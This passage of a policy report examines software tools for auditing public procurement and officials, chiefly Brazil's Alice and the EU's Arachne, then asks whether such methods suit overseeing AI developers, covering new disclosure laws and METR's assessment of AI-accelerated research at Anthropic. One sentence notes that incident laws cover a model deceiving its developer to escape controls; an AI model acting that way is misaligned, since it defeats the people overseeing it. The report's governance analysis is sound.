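The workload also varies over the year. Brazil's defence ministry received two reports from the CGU's tool in January 2025 and 22 in November. If staff have to review a tender before bidding closes, they can't put off work from a busy month until a quieter one.

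### Alice

The CGU's tool is called Alice, short for the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira (2022), in *Alice*, trace it to a list that the comptroller's office in the state of Mato Grosso circulated in 2014. The list described 21 common ways tender notices restrict competition, and the CGU wanted software that could look for these restrictions without an auditor reading every notice. The agency had also lost more than a quarter of its staff between 2012 and 2020.

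Alice is meant to catch problems before the buyer signs a contract. Borges, Belga and colleagues, in *ALICE*, describe a daily routine with four stages:

1. **Collection.** The software downloads new notices from purchasing portals and the official gazette, about 500 tenders a day.
2. **Analysis.** It runs 37 automated tests. Some are text rules, which search the documents for wording typical of restrictive clauses. Others compare the purchase with government databases, for example to find a supplier that the state has banned. Another test looks for inflated prices.
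3. **Communication.** It emails the results to auditors and to the internal audit units of public bodies.
4. **Audit.** For the most critical purchases, it opens a task in the CGU's audit system. An auditor then confirms or dismisses the alert.

The review can take as little as eight days, while a conventional audit takes about 400 on average. The shorter review often gives the buyer time to change the terms before firms bid.

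In 2016 the CGU shared the code with the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending on behalf of Congress. In its version, the court added a random forest, a model that learns from examples, to the fixed text rules. The CGU has since added its own learned classifiers for technology and medical purchases.

One of Alice's developers said that auditors at the court complained of overloaded inboxes and had too few staff to check every alert. The software's accuracy was 88% in testing and 74% in later audits, but neither figure measures the share of emails that deserved an auditor's time.

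The CGU had trouble too, and temporarily shut Alice down in 2016 because of technical and organisational problems. It later set up a committee of purchasing specialists to validate the tests and switched off the worst-performing ones. Borges and colleagues report that fewer false alarms made users trust the tool more. Rocha and colleagues think the crucial change was that the CGU made reviewing the alerts part of its auditors' ordinary work, with strong support from senior managers.

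### What the official figures on Alice mean

The figures below come from Rocha and colleagues for 2021, the local news site Jornal Panorama Minas for 2024, and CGU for 2025.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases analysed | 139,566 | 118,069 | 284,279 |
| Purchases by bodies that the CGU audits | 35,461 | 19,904 | 88,101 |
| Alerts about those purchases | 4,528 | – | 8,790 |
| Recorded reviews (2021) or preventive audits | 646 | 206 | 317 |

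The CGU's report also gives a total of 193,435 purchases for 2025, but the two groups it lists add up to 284,279. The rise since 2024 may reflect wider coverage or a different way of counting.

In 2025 the CGU carried out one preventive audit for every 28 important alerts. Someone may still have acted on the other 27, because buyers also receive alerts, and Rocha and colleagues note that an unrecorded phone call from an auditor may resolve some problems. The CGU has about 1,157 audit staff, so 8,790 alerts is fewer than eight per person a year. Staff could probably check each alert briefly but not audit each one fully, because they also audit health programmes, pensions and hundreds of towns.

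How well the CGU uses its time on those 317 audits depends on how many alerts are right. One ministry, defence, has published a count. Its internal control office received 127 reports from Alice in 2025, 29 of them with alerts. According to Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026), the office judged one alert well-founded and 28 unfounded, a precision of about 3%.

*Matriz de Evidências*, the annex that gives the office's reasons, shows how an alert can go wrong. One alert concerned a requirement that companies hold a certain registration. The office dismissed it because the buyer would ask for the registration only after awarding the contract, and had not disqualified any company for lacking it. A text rule can detect such a requirement much more easily than it can determine when the requirement applies.

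The ministry's count is weak evidence about Alice as a whole. It covers only 29 alerts, and the office had a reason to be lenient because it was judging its own ministry's purchases. But if the CGU's alerts were no better, about 300 of the 8,790 would be well-founded. Because the CGU can audit so few alerts, ranking them well matters more than how many there are. A perfect ranking would put nearly all the well-founded alerts among the 317 that the CGU audited, while a random choice would include about 11.

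Reviewers can also disagree about whether an alert is right. Muniz, Montenegro and colleagues found in *Inovações na análise de preços do sistema ALICE* that CGU auditors had no standard way to determine the market price of what a buyer wanted. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same alert for an inflated price.

The financial results are hard to interpret. From 2019 to June 2022, the CGU recorded 9.7 billion reais in tenders that buyers suspended or cancelled after an alert, because of signs of fraud or error. This is the full value of the tenders, not the amount saved. A hospital that suspends a tender for medicines, for example, still needs them and will usually buy them later on corrected terms.

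The CGU also counts "financial benefits", which generally come from lower cost estimates, smaller quantities or cancelled purchases. In 2024, completed preventive audits saved 257 million reais. After an alert about a road project, for example, the buyer reduced the estimated cost by about 100 million.

The CGU's report for 2025 values the 70 financial benefits credited to Alice at 2.98 billion reais in the minister's introduction, but at 2.98 *million* in the chapter on audits. The larger figure seems more likely, since the smaller one would mean an average of only about 43,000 reais per benefit. Even if it is correct, little of that sum can have been an immediate saving. The CGU estimates the benefits of all its audits in 2025, including those from Alice, at 40.6 billion reais, of which only 525 million had an immediate impact.

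These benefits are measured against what the buyer had planned to spend. If a ministry overestimates a price and bidders would have undercut it anyway, correcting the estimate saves less than the recorded amount. The figures also include honest mistakes as well as fraud, so they cannot show how much corruption Alice prevented.

In 2025 the CGU finished connecting Alice to the federal purchasing portal, where buyers can use it to check their own documents. Like publishing red flags, this helps honest buyers correct mistakes but also helps dishonest ones avoid alerts.

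People will continue to make the final judgement. Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*, reports that on 2 December 2026 the CGU adopted an AI policy that requires human supervision and gives existing systems 180 days to comply. Mandatory supervision protects buyers from automatic accusations, but it also means the number of reviewers will keep limiting what Alice can achieve.

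### Do audits reduce corruption?

Economists have compared places that faced different levels of oversight to test directly whether officials behave better because they expect to be checked. A count of stopped tenders cannot measure any such effect.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Normally, government auditors checked about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for them to check every project in a randomly chosen group of villages, and told those villages before construction began. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. Olken combined these estimates with local prices and wages to calculate what each road should have cost, and compared that with the village's reported spending.

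In villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points, which is a large effect, but roughly a fifth of the money was still missing even though everyone knew that auditors were coming. An audit does not guarantee that anyone will find the theft or punish it. In the audited villages, relatives of the people in charge were also more likely to get jobs on the project, so some officials may have switched to a form of favouritism that was harder to penalise.

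Olken also tested monitoring by residents. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to meetings where officials had to account for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. On average, missing spending hardly changed. The invitations reduced theft from wages, which villagers could notice in their own pay, but not theft from materials, which made up most of the money.

A Brazilian experiment tested a smaller increase in audit risk. In 2009 the CGU told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk from about 5% to 25%. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) found that the share of purchases with irregularities fell by about 15 percentage points. It found no improvement in the quality of local health services or in how well municipalities followed the rules of a cash-benefit programme.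 The threat seems to have worked best on purchasing, where auditors can check documents and the law sets out clear procedures.

An audit can also reduce later corruption in the same town. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used the CGU's audit lottery, which sometimes drew the same municipality twice, to compare towns that had already been audited with towns facing their first audit. A previous audit reduced corruption by about 8% and made later legal action, such as a conviction or a police raid, about 20% more likely. The paper attributes most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. If that is right, deterrence also weakens when cases that begin with an alert never reach court.

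Voters can punish corrupt officials without a court. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 Brazilian municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004. A lottery had sent auditors to some before the election and to others after it. Where auditors found two corrupt violations, publishing the report before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The reduction was about 11 points in towns with a local radio station, where more people were likely to hear about the audit.

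The two Brazilian studies of corruption measure it by what auditors find. This is a weakness because officials who expect an audit, or have been through one, may steal less or simply keep tidier records. Olken's engineers measured the roads directly, so better paperwork alone could not have produced the Indonesian result.

### Tá de Pé

Citizen-built tools usually lack the power that makes an audit threatening. The charity Transparência Brasil built Tá de Pé (roughly, "is it standing?") to let people monitor the construction of schools and nurseries. It included a phone app and a Twitter bot. Users reported on building sites, and the charity could then press the authorities to explain delays.

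*Bottom-up Accountability and Public Service Provision* (Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti, 2020) tested the tool in a field experiment and found that it had no effect on school construction and that local politicians were unresponsive to individual requests about delays. This fits Olken's weak results for village meetings and the lower house's response to Rosie's supporters. In all three cases, citizens could ask questions but could not make officials answer or penalize them.

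The experiment's result may not apply to every citizen-built tool. Tá de Pé dealt with unfinished schools, which can result from a bankrupt builder or late federal payments as well as from corruption, so a mayor who wanted to finish a school might not have had the money. A tool that sent well-documented cases to an auditor or a television programme might do better.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured whether a machine-learning tool reduces corruption. The experiments above tested audits, the threat of audits, publicity and monitoring by citizens. Tá de Pé is the only software among them, and it collected reports from people instead of learning from past cases. Simulations suggest that a model could help Brazil's auditors find many more corrupt towns, but they don't show whether this would prevent corruption.

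The results from random audits may not hold when a model chooses whom to audit. A lottery gives every mayor the same chance of being audited. If a model ranks towns instead, mayors of high-scoring towns have more reason to be careful, and mayors who learn that their towns score low have less. Total corruption could rise or fall, depending on how each group responds.

Alice would suit such a test because it already produces far more alerts than the CGU can audit. The agency could keep auditing the most serious cases and choose at random which of the rest to audit. Researchers could then compare the next few purchases by the audited and unaudited buyers in the randomly chosen cases. The people reviewing those purchases should not know which buyers were audited, or they might look harder at one group.

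If an audit reduced the share of later purchases that are irregular from 20% to 15%, the test would need about 900 purchases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 317 reviews a year, the CGU would take almost six years to check all 1,800. Using data that the portal already records, such as prices and the number of bidders, would take much less work, but officials could improve those figures without becoming more honest.

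## Why these tools are rare and who resists them

The evidence on how common these tools are comes from partial counts, and the fullest covers Brazil. A survey there found 31 anti-corruption tools in use in 2020. Public agencies built 23 of them, IBM supplied one to the Federal Police, and civil society built seven. But an anti-corruption tool does not necessarily check officials. The survey's descriptions allow a rough sorting:

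| What the tool does | State-built (24) | Citizen-built (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks importers, benefit claimants or suspected cartels | At least 5 | 0 |
| Answers the public's questions, searches texts or assigns cases | At least 4 | 0 |
| May check people who hold public power | At most 15 | 7 |

At most 22 of the 31 tools are therefore upward oversight. That is a large share, but the survey covered only anti-corruption tools, so it doesn't show how many tools check citizens for other reasons. It excluded, for example, a customs system that uses face recognition to select travellers for inspection. Brazil is also a favourable case, chosen partly because it has so many of these tools. Even there, 72% of 263 public agencies told the federal audit court in 2022 that they used no AI, so the tools are rare partly for reasons unrelated to whom they check.

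*Detection of fraud in public procurement using data-driven methods* (2025) selected 93 studies from over 6,000 papers and found that few had used their methods in real systems to detect new cases. Most of the studies that used machine learning looked for collusion among firms, while researchers looking for favouritism by officials mainly used statistical analysis. The review probably understates actual use, because audit offices seldom write academic papers and some keep their tools secret.

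In *Artificial Intelligence in Anti-Corruption*, Gerli (2026) studied public purchasing in Italy, Germany, Estonia and Cyprus and described the tools there as "emergent". U4 says governments around the world are increasingly adopting them. Both can be true if the number of tools is growing from a low base. Tools that check officials are probably much rarer than tools that check citizens, but none of these sources counts both kinds in the same way.

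### The political argument

One explanation is that people in power have little reason to build tools that monitor them. Officials decide which records to keep, how much funding audit offices get and what outsiders can legally see. They would also lose the most from a tool that worked, while the benefit would be spread thinly over the whole population.

Suppose a tool would prevent 20 million euros of overcharging a year in a country of 10 million people. Each resident would gain two euros, which is little reason to write to a member of parliament. If 200 officials and contractors were sharing the 20 million, each would lose 100,000 euros and have a strong reason to stop the tool. By this argument, countries will build fewer of these tools than they should.

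Control over budgets seems to matter less than this suggests, at least when a tool is first built. Brazilian civil servants wrote most of the state-built tools themselves, often in small groups or alone, so nobody had to approve a large contract. Outsiders can also back a tool. Diálogo Político (2025) reports that a university think tank and the development bank CAF developed VigIA for Bogotá's oversight office. But VigIA still depends on the city for data, because it uses the city's own purchasing records.

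Some officials also gain from upward oversight. China's leaders use it to discipline their subordinates, and Brazil's federal comptroller can audit mayors without exposing the ministers above it. An independent audit office has reason to find wrongdoing because that is its job. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts works on behalf of Congress, so ministries cannot simply veto its tools.

The benefits can be concentrated too. A firm that loses a rigged tender has a lot to gain from exposing it, and so does an opposition party before an election. But Serenata de Amor lost most of its donors after the first campaign, which is roughly how the argument implies ordinary citizens would behave.

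With these corrections, the argument explains more about whom the tools check than about how many there are. Brazil's citizen-built tools cover areas that the state-built ones leave out, including legislators' expenses, school construction and food for schools. An innocent explanation is that each agency builds tools for its own legal duties, but legislators set those duties and have little reason to order close checks of their own expenses.

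The tax authority's program ContÁgil shows that a tool built for another purpose can help investigate officials. The authority built it to find tax fraud and money laundering. In Operation Car Wash, a huge corruption investigation that began in 2014, it helped connect shell companies and intermediaries to politicians and senior civil servants. This required investigators with the power to pursue those people, but not a new model.

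### Poor data, few labels and too few investigators

These tools may also be rare simply because they are hard to build and harder to use. The 2025 review found few public datasets on purchasing fraud, so researchers have difficulty testing or reusing one another's methods. Brazilian developers complained that even law enforcement agencies could not get some of the data they needed, and that many government systems could not exchange records. Reliable labels are also scarce. Even if a tool works, its alerts may go to an office, such as Brazil's comptroller, that can audit only a small fraction of them.

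This explanation accounts for tools that fail even when nobody tries to block them. Gerli identifies "human friction", "defensive scepticism" and "compliance friction" as reasons that attempts to adopt AI against corruption fail. These sound closer to reluctance and legal caution than to a cover-up, although a sceptic may also have something to hide.

But a shortage of labels cannot be the whole explanation. Dataprev, a Brazilian state technology company, trained its benefit-fraud tool on only 3,000 to 6,000 benefits, and the audit lottery had produced results for 1,481 municipalities. The comparison is imperfect because benefit files are more uniform than town budgets, but governments can start with a few thousand cases when they want a tool.

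Poor data can also be a political choice. Rosie could run only one check on senators because of a data problem that the Senate could have fixed.

On this evidence, shortages explain better than politics why finished tools stall, but politics better explains whom the tools leave out. Sabotage has rarely been proven. The clearest case is in Madagascar, where customs IT staff diverted declarations from the outside company. The only source for the reported shutdown of China's Zero Trust is one newspaper article.

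### Who resists, and why

| Who resists | Main reason | Example | What might reduce the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with something to hide | Fear of exposure | Customs staff in Madagascar | Taking control of the data away from them |
| Auditors | Too many alerts | Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts | Fewer alerts, in a better order |
| Agencies that run tools | Fear that officials will evade known methods | Ukraine's secret risk rules | Confidential review by outside experts |
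| Governments | Cost, data protection and loss of control | Germany and Finland on the EU's Arachne system | A trial that measures the benefits |
| Courts | Privacy | Two EU rulings in 2022 | Checking data without publishing all of it |

Auditors' resistance is probably the easiest to overcome. Brazilian customs inspectors at first distrusted Sisam, a program that predicts errors in import declarations, but began to rely on it when more of its predictions proved correct. Sisam checks importers, so the inspectors had no personal reason to want it to fail. An auditor whose superiors might appear in the alerts could be harder to persuade.

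Secrecy is harder to assess from outside. The court of accounts of Rio de Janeiro state refused to disclose even general information about the data and software behind Iris, its tool for spotting shell companies. When Brazil's Federal Police received a request about AI tools, they first said they had no contract for any. After an appeal that cited their own public videos and reports, they gave incomplete answers about three tools, saying that more detail could compromise investigations. That may be true of an exact threshold, but it is a poor reason for not disclosing that a tool exists when the agency has already publicised it.

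An official with something to hide is likely to cite privacy, cost or false alarms rather than admit it. Offering a remedy is one way to test such an objection. If an agency says that publication would help criminals but then refuses a confidential review, its stated reason was probably not the main one.

### The dispute over Arachne

The EU's longest-running argument about such a tool concerns Arachne, which the European Commission developed to find fraud and conflicts of interest in EU-funded projects. National authorities supply the names of beneficiaries, contractors and owners. The software compares them with two commercial databases, Orbis for company ownership and World Compliance for sanctions and for politicians, their families and their associates. It then scores each project by fixed rules.

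Most of the people and companies that Arachne checks receive public money without holding public power, so the tool is only partly upward oversight. But it can reveal that a winning firm belongs to a politician's relative. It also covers spending that national and regional officials manage, so governments have an interest in who sees the results.

Arachne was voluntary at first. In May 2022 the Commission proposed making it compulsory for all EU spending after 2027. According to IEU Monitoring, this was in line with calls from the European Parliament. That October the Bundesrat (2022), Germany's upper house, which represents the states, asked the federal government to reject compulsory use unless the Commission could answer a list of objections. The Bundesrat said that member states had refused similar proposals before.

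The Bundesrat objected mainly that the Commission had never shown that Arachne worked better than national tools. The proposal had no assessment of costs and benefits, and the Bundesrat knew of no evaluation of the pilot uses. It also objected that Arachne would spread sensitive data, such as owners' dates of birth, to users across Europe whom the member states could not choose. It did not object to voluntary use.

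The argument continued that December in the European Commission's *Replies to the Council’s Budget Committee follow-up questions on the Financial Regulation* (2022). Germany said that Arachne produced a huge number of red flags, many of them false, and that users could not work out how it had generated them. The Commission answered that it investigated errors in the data, countries could set their own parameters, and nobody had to follow up every flag. This reassured officials that they would keep their discretion, but it did not explain how Arachne generated the flags.

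Simple arithmetic shows why a tool like this can raise so many flags. Suppose each indicator wrongly fires on 1% of clean projects, independently of the others. With *n* indicators, the chance that a clean project triggers at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The original Arachne had 107 indicators, which would give a clean project a 66% chance of at least one false flag. Its successor has 78, which would reduce the chance to 54%. These figures are only illustrative, because real indicators overlap and a single flag may barely affect the overall score. But they suggest that removing weak indicators could help more than adding new ones.

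Finland asked whether Arachne could stay voluntary. According to *Overview Of Member States’ Replies* (2022), countries like Finland said the burden of adapting their data protection laws was keeping them from using it. Belgium said the bodies that controlled its EU spending did not count as "competent authorities" under its anti-money-laundering rules, so they could see only the public part of the register of company owners, which lacked full dates of birth. Belgium was changing its law to give them access. The Commission replied that member states already had to collect this information and that it was not sure it saw Belgium's point.

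The Commission's best argument was that the tool becomes more useful to everyone when every country supplies data. A company that claims the same cost in two countries is easy to miss if only one of them has uploaded its records. By September 2024, 14 of the 27 member states were uploading data on farm spending. If every pair of countries were equally likely to be involved, both countries' records would be available in only about a quarter of such cases:

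(14 × 13) / (27 × 26) = 26%

The Commission also argued, less convincingly, that most countries' voluntary use of Arachne proved that its benefits exceeded the burden. That may be true for those countries, but their choice is weak evidence about the countries that did not use it.

Under the eventual compromise, countries must supply data from 2028, but use of the tool remains voluntary, according to the European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?*. A government will therefore be able to send in its records and never open the alerts. But EU institutions also use the tool, so national officials may not be the only ones who can see a suspicious project. A new version, Arachne+, replaced the original between April and June 2026. The Commission will assess by the end of 2027 whether the tool is ready, and the EU will then reconsider making its use compulsory.

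Evidence about Arachne's value has improved only slightly since 2022. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025), which covers farm spending, lists 11 member states that both supplied data and used the results. Of the 25 countries or paying agencies that replied to a survey, 15 said they used Arachne, and a third of those said it had helped them find irregularities or fraud. The report does not give the number of alerts they had to check. Of the ten that did not use it, half cited limited technical capacity, and seven planned to start using it.

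These answers support the explanation based on shortages, although an agency worried about exposure would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. The objections from Finland and Germany also support it. Both countries usually do well in international rankings of perceived corruption, so they probably weren't objecting to protect widespread theft. They may expect less benefit from the tool, which makes the same paperwork harder to accept. The political argument still fits one part of the dispute. The Bundesrat represents Germany's state governments, some of which the EU's auditors had examined in an audit of conflicts of interest. The state governments had an interest in deciding who could look at their projects.

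### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

In August 2022 the Court of Justice limited what governments may publish from officials' declarations. Lithuania's ethics commission had found that the director of a publicly funded environmental body had broken the law by failing to declare his interests. He argued that publishing the declaration online would violate his privacy and the privacy of the people he would have to name.

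The Court held that EU law did not allow Lithuania to publish online the names of such a director's spouse, partner, relatives or acquaintances, or a list of transactions above 3,000 euros. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the Court treated it as sensitive data. It did not object to officials filing this information with the ethics commission for checking. It also said that publishing an official's business interests, and gifts worth more than 150 euros from people other than close relatives, could be justified.

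One of the ethics commission's main arguments was that it had too few staff to check every declaration and needed the public's help. The Court replied that a lack of resources cannot justify interfering with fundamental rights. That ruling undermines a common argument for citizen-built tools, that volunteers can examine files officials have no time to open.

Hoppe (2023), in *Anticorruption, Privacy, and (Gay) Family*, reads the ruling as support for financial disclosure, with limits only on particularly far-reaching systems. This describes the law fairly. The Court also said the balance depends on how senior the official is and how serious corruption is in the country, so a minister might have to accept more publicity than the director did. But relatives' names are some of the most useful data for software, because corrupt officials often put assets in those names.

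The second ruling concerned registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies. An EU directive required member states to open this information to everyone. A Luxembourg company and the owner of another challenged the rule, and the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down on 22 November 2022. Its press release on the judgment, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), says that public access could help to prevent money laundering but went further than was strictly necessary. Anyone could read, keep and spread details of an owner's finances.

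The Court compared public access with an earlier system that gave access to authorities, certain other bodies and anyone who could show a legitimate interest. The Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court did not accept that this justified public access. A legitimate-interest test can work for a journalist who wants to look up one company, but it is less suitable for a program that compares every bidder in a country with every owner, unless the register grants access in bulk.

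Together, the rulings increase the advantage of state-built tools over citizen-built ones. To connect an official to a firm that won a contract, a program often needs the names of the official's relatives and the firm's owners. Authorities can still collect and compare both, but volunteers, who are the most independent of the government, have lost some of this data and may no longer find either set of names in public.

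### Objections of principle

Some objections would remain even if every tool had good data and enough staff.

**False accusation.** In the same resolution, the Bundesrat objected to a plan to publicly exclude companies from EU-funded projects over suspected crimes before a final court judgment. It warned that this would abandon the presumption of innocence and could lead to claims for damages if the suspicion proved wrong. The same concern applies to officials whom software wrongly flags. Supporters of these tools usually reply that an alert only starts a check, and the Commission stresses that Arachne makes no decisions.

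That reply works only if the people who receive alerts feel free to dismiss them. An auditor who has to explain every ignored alert, but never a pointless investigation, will tend to investigate. Requiring a written reason for either choice would be fairer. Developers also need to look for bias before they release a tool. One Brazilian developer, who had helped create at least two of the tools, paused for a long time when an interviewer asked whether he worried about bias, then said no.

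**Privacy.** Officials accept some scrutiny when they take a public job, but their children and partners have not made that choice. Yet if a rule protected relatives completely, corrupt officials could hide money in their relatives' names. Letting an authority match relatives' names privately and publish only confirmed problems protects most families. But the public then has to trust the authority, which is hard if it answers to the officials it checks.

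**Selective use against opponents.** A government that controls a tool can use it to investigate its rivals and spare its allies. Arachne gives some reason for concern, because the Commission acknowledged that the tool might process data revealing political opinions. Defenders can reply that governments could already choose their targets by hand, and that a tool that scores everyone at least leaves a record of the people investigators passed over.

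Such a record can expose bias. Suppose ten mayors from the governing party and ten from the opposition all have the same high score, and auditors have time to audit only 11. If they choose two from the governing party and nine from the opposition, they will need a good explanation. A random choice would include two or fewer governing-party mayors only about 0.3% of the time.

This safeguard works only if someone outside the government can see both the scores and the list of audits. It also fails if the rules behind the scores are biased, for example by counting criticism of the leadership as misconduct. In a country where no court, opposition party or newspaper can demand the records, a more accurate tool may simply help the government find something incriminating about everyone and then choose whom to punish.

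## Whether the methods carry over to overseeing AI developers

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They hold no public office, so checking them is not strictly upward oversight. But like a ministry, a developer makes decisions that affect many people outside it and holds nearly all the records of how it made them.

The case for borrowing the methods is an argument from analogy. Software helps a small staff find problems among more contracts, declarations and expense claims than it could ever read. AI developers also produce more records than a regulator could read, so similar software should help a regulator check them. This follows only if developers resemble public bodies in five ways:

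1. They keep standard records, and the law compels them to do so.
2. An outsider has a right to see those records.
3. The rules are clear enough to check a record against.
4. Past cases show what wrongdoing looks like.
5. Someone can impose a penalty.

Governments often fall short on some of these too. Brazil's lower house published its members' expense claims and set clear limits on them, but answered few of the complaints it received.

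### Compulsory records that are not standard

Until 2025 developers mostly decided for themselves what to publish about safety. Three sets of rules have since narrowed that choice:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main document | Published safety framework | Published safety framework | Framework and model reports sent to the EU's AI Office |
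| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for, which results would trigger extra precautions, and what those precautions are. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared bills in California, New York and Michigan in mid-2025, and all three required such a document. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on this approach is emerging among state and international rules. The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's compulsory duties.

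The documents are now compulsory, but they are not standardized enough for software to compare them easily. Every Ukrainian official fills in the same boxes, so a program can compare one declaration with 600,000 others. Each AI developer writes its framework in its own words and chooses its own tests. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has published a comparison of the companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements that the policies share are still far less uniform than the fields in a form.

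Legal definitions of an incident also vary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a 2026 federal draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would count some incidents that harmed nobody, which the state laws mostly do not. But it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls, which the state laws cover. A database built on one definition would therefore miss cases that the other includes.

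Volunteers have access to even less information. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries of them, starting in 2027. Nobody outside government could use the reports to build a tool like Rosie, the program that checked Brazilian legislators' expenses.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

SB 53 gives outsiders no right to inspect a developer's internal records. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. Elsewhere an inspector usually needs the developer's consent, and the developer sets the terms.

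METR has obtained that consent several times. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models. Anthropic's terms became more generous over the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over the METR team's risk analysis, but the company can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI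 Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. The IMF suggested much the same compromise for Ukraine's secret risk rules.

The first big test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, a developer may advance faster than outsiders can check.

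METR's work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR also learned when most employees got access to each unreleased model, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

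The main calculation used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests:

speed-up = yearly rise in the index since October 2025 / yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A speed-up of 1.9 means that if the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it is now rising by 19. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Drawing partly on evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR's staff were not unanimous. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

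Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR was allowed to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible because rivals would want to know what makes research faster. But the redactions also remove the evidence that outsiders would need to challenge either METR or Anthropic.

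Access still revealed something that no public document contained. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that was the true figure, the public wording was correct, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

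Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities midway through. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. But Anthropic supplied the data, could edit the published evidence and had agreed to the access voluntarily, so it kept most of the four powers of control. METR said it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

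Elected representatives have so far had less access than METR. On 27 November the House of Commons committee for business and science asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential disclosure would answer the objection about rivals. The report could still leak, but Anthropic already accepts that risk with METR. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

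The fear of leaks is reasonable, because every outside inspector gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator that held the secrets of every leading developer would attract more determined attackers.

### A rule with a number in it

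SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework but leaves most of the content to the developer. Like legislators who write their own expense rules, developers are therefore tempted to keep their commitments vague so that nobody can prove a breach.

Some duties are clear enough for anyone to check, such as publishing a report with a new model. The 15-day limit for reporting an incident is harder to check because it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and outsiders have to take the developer's word for that date.

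Anthropic's policy contains a threshold that appears as precise as a procurement red flag. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that automating the research caused the acceleration, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

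A program could easily compare a number with 2, but calculating the number is hard, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values on both sides of the threshold. The answer may also depend on how one interprets the second condition. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to only 1.8 times the old one. A reader could conclude that the threshold has been crossed, because AI plausibly explains most of the change, or that it has not, because AI's own contribution is less than a doubling.

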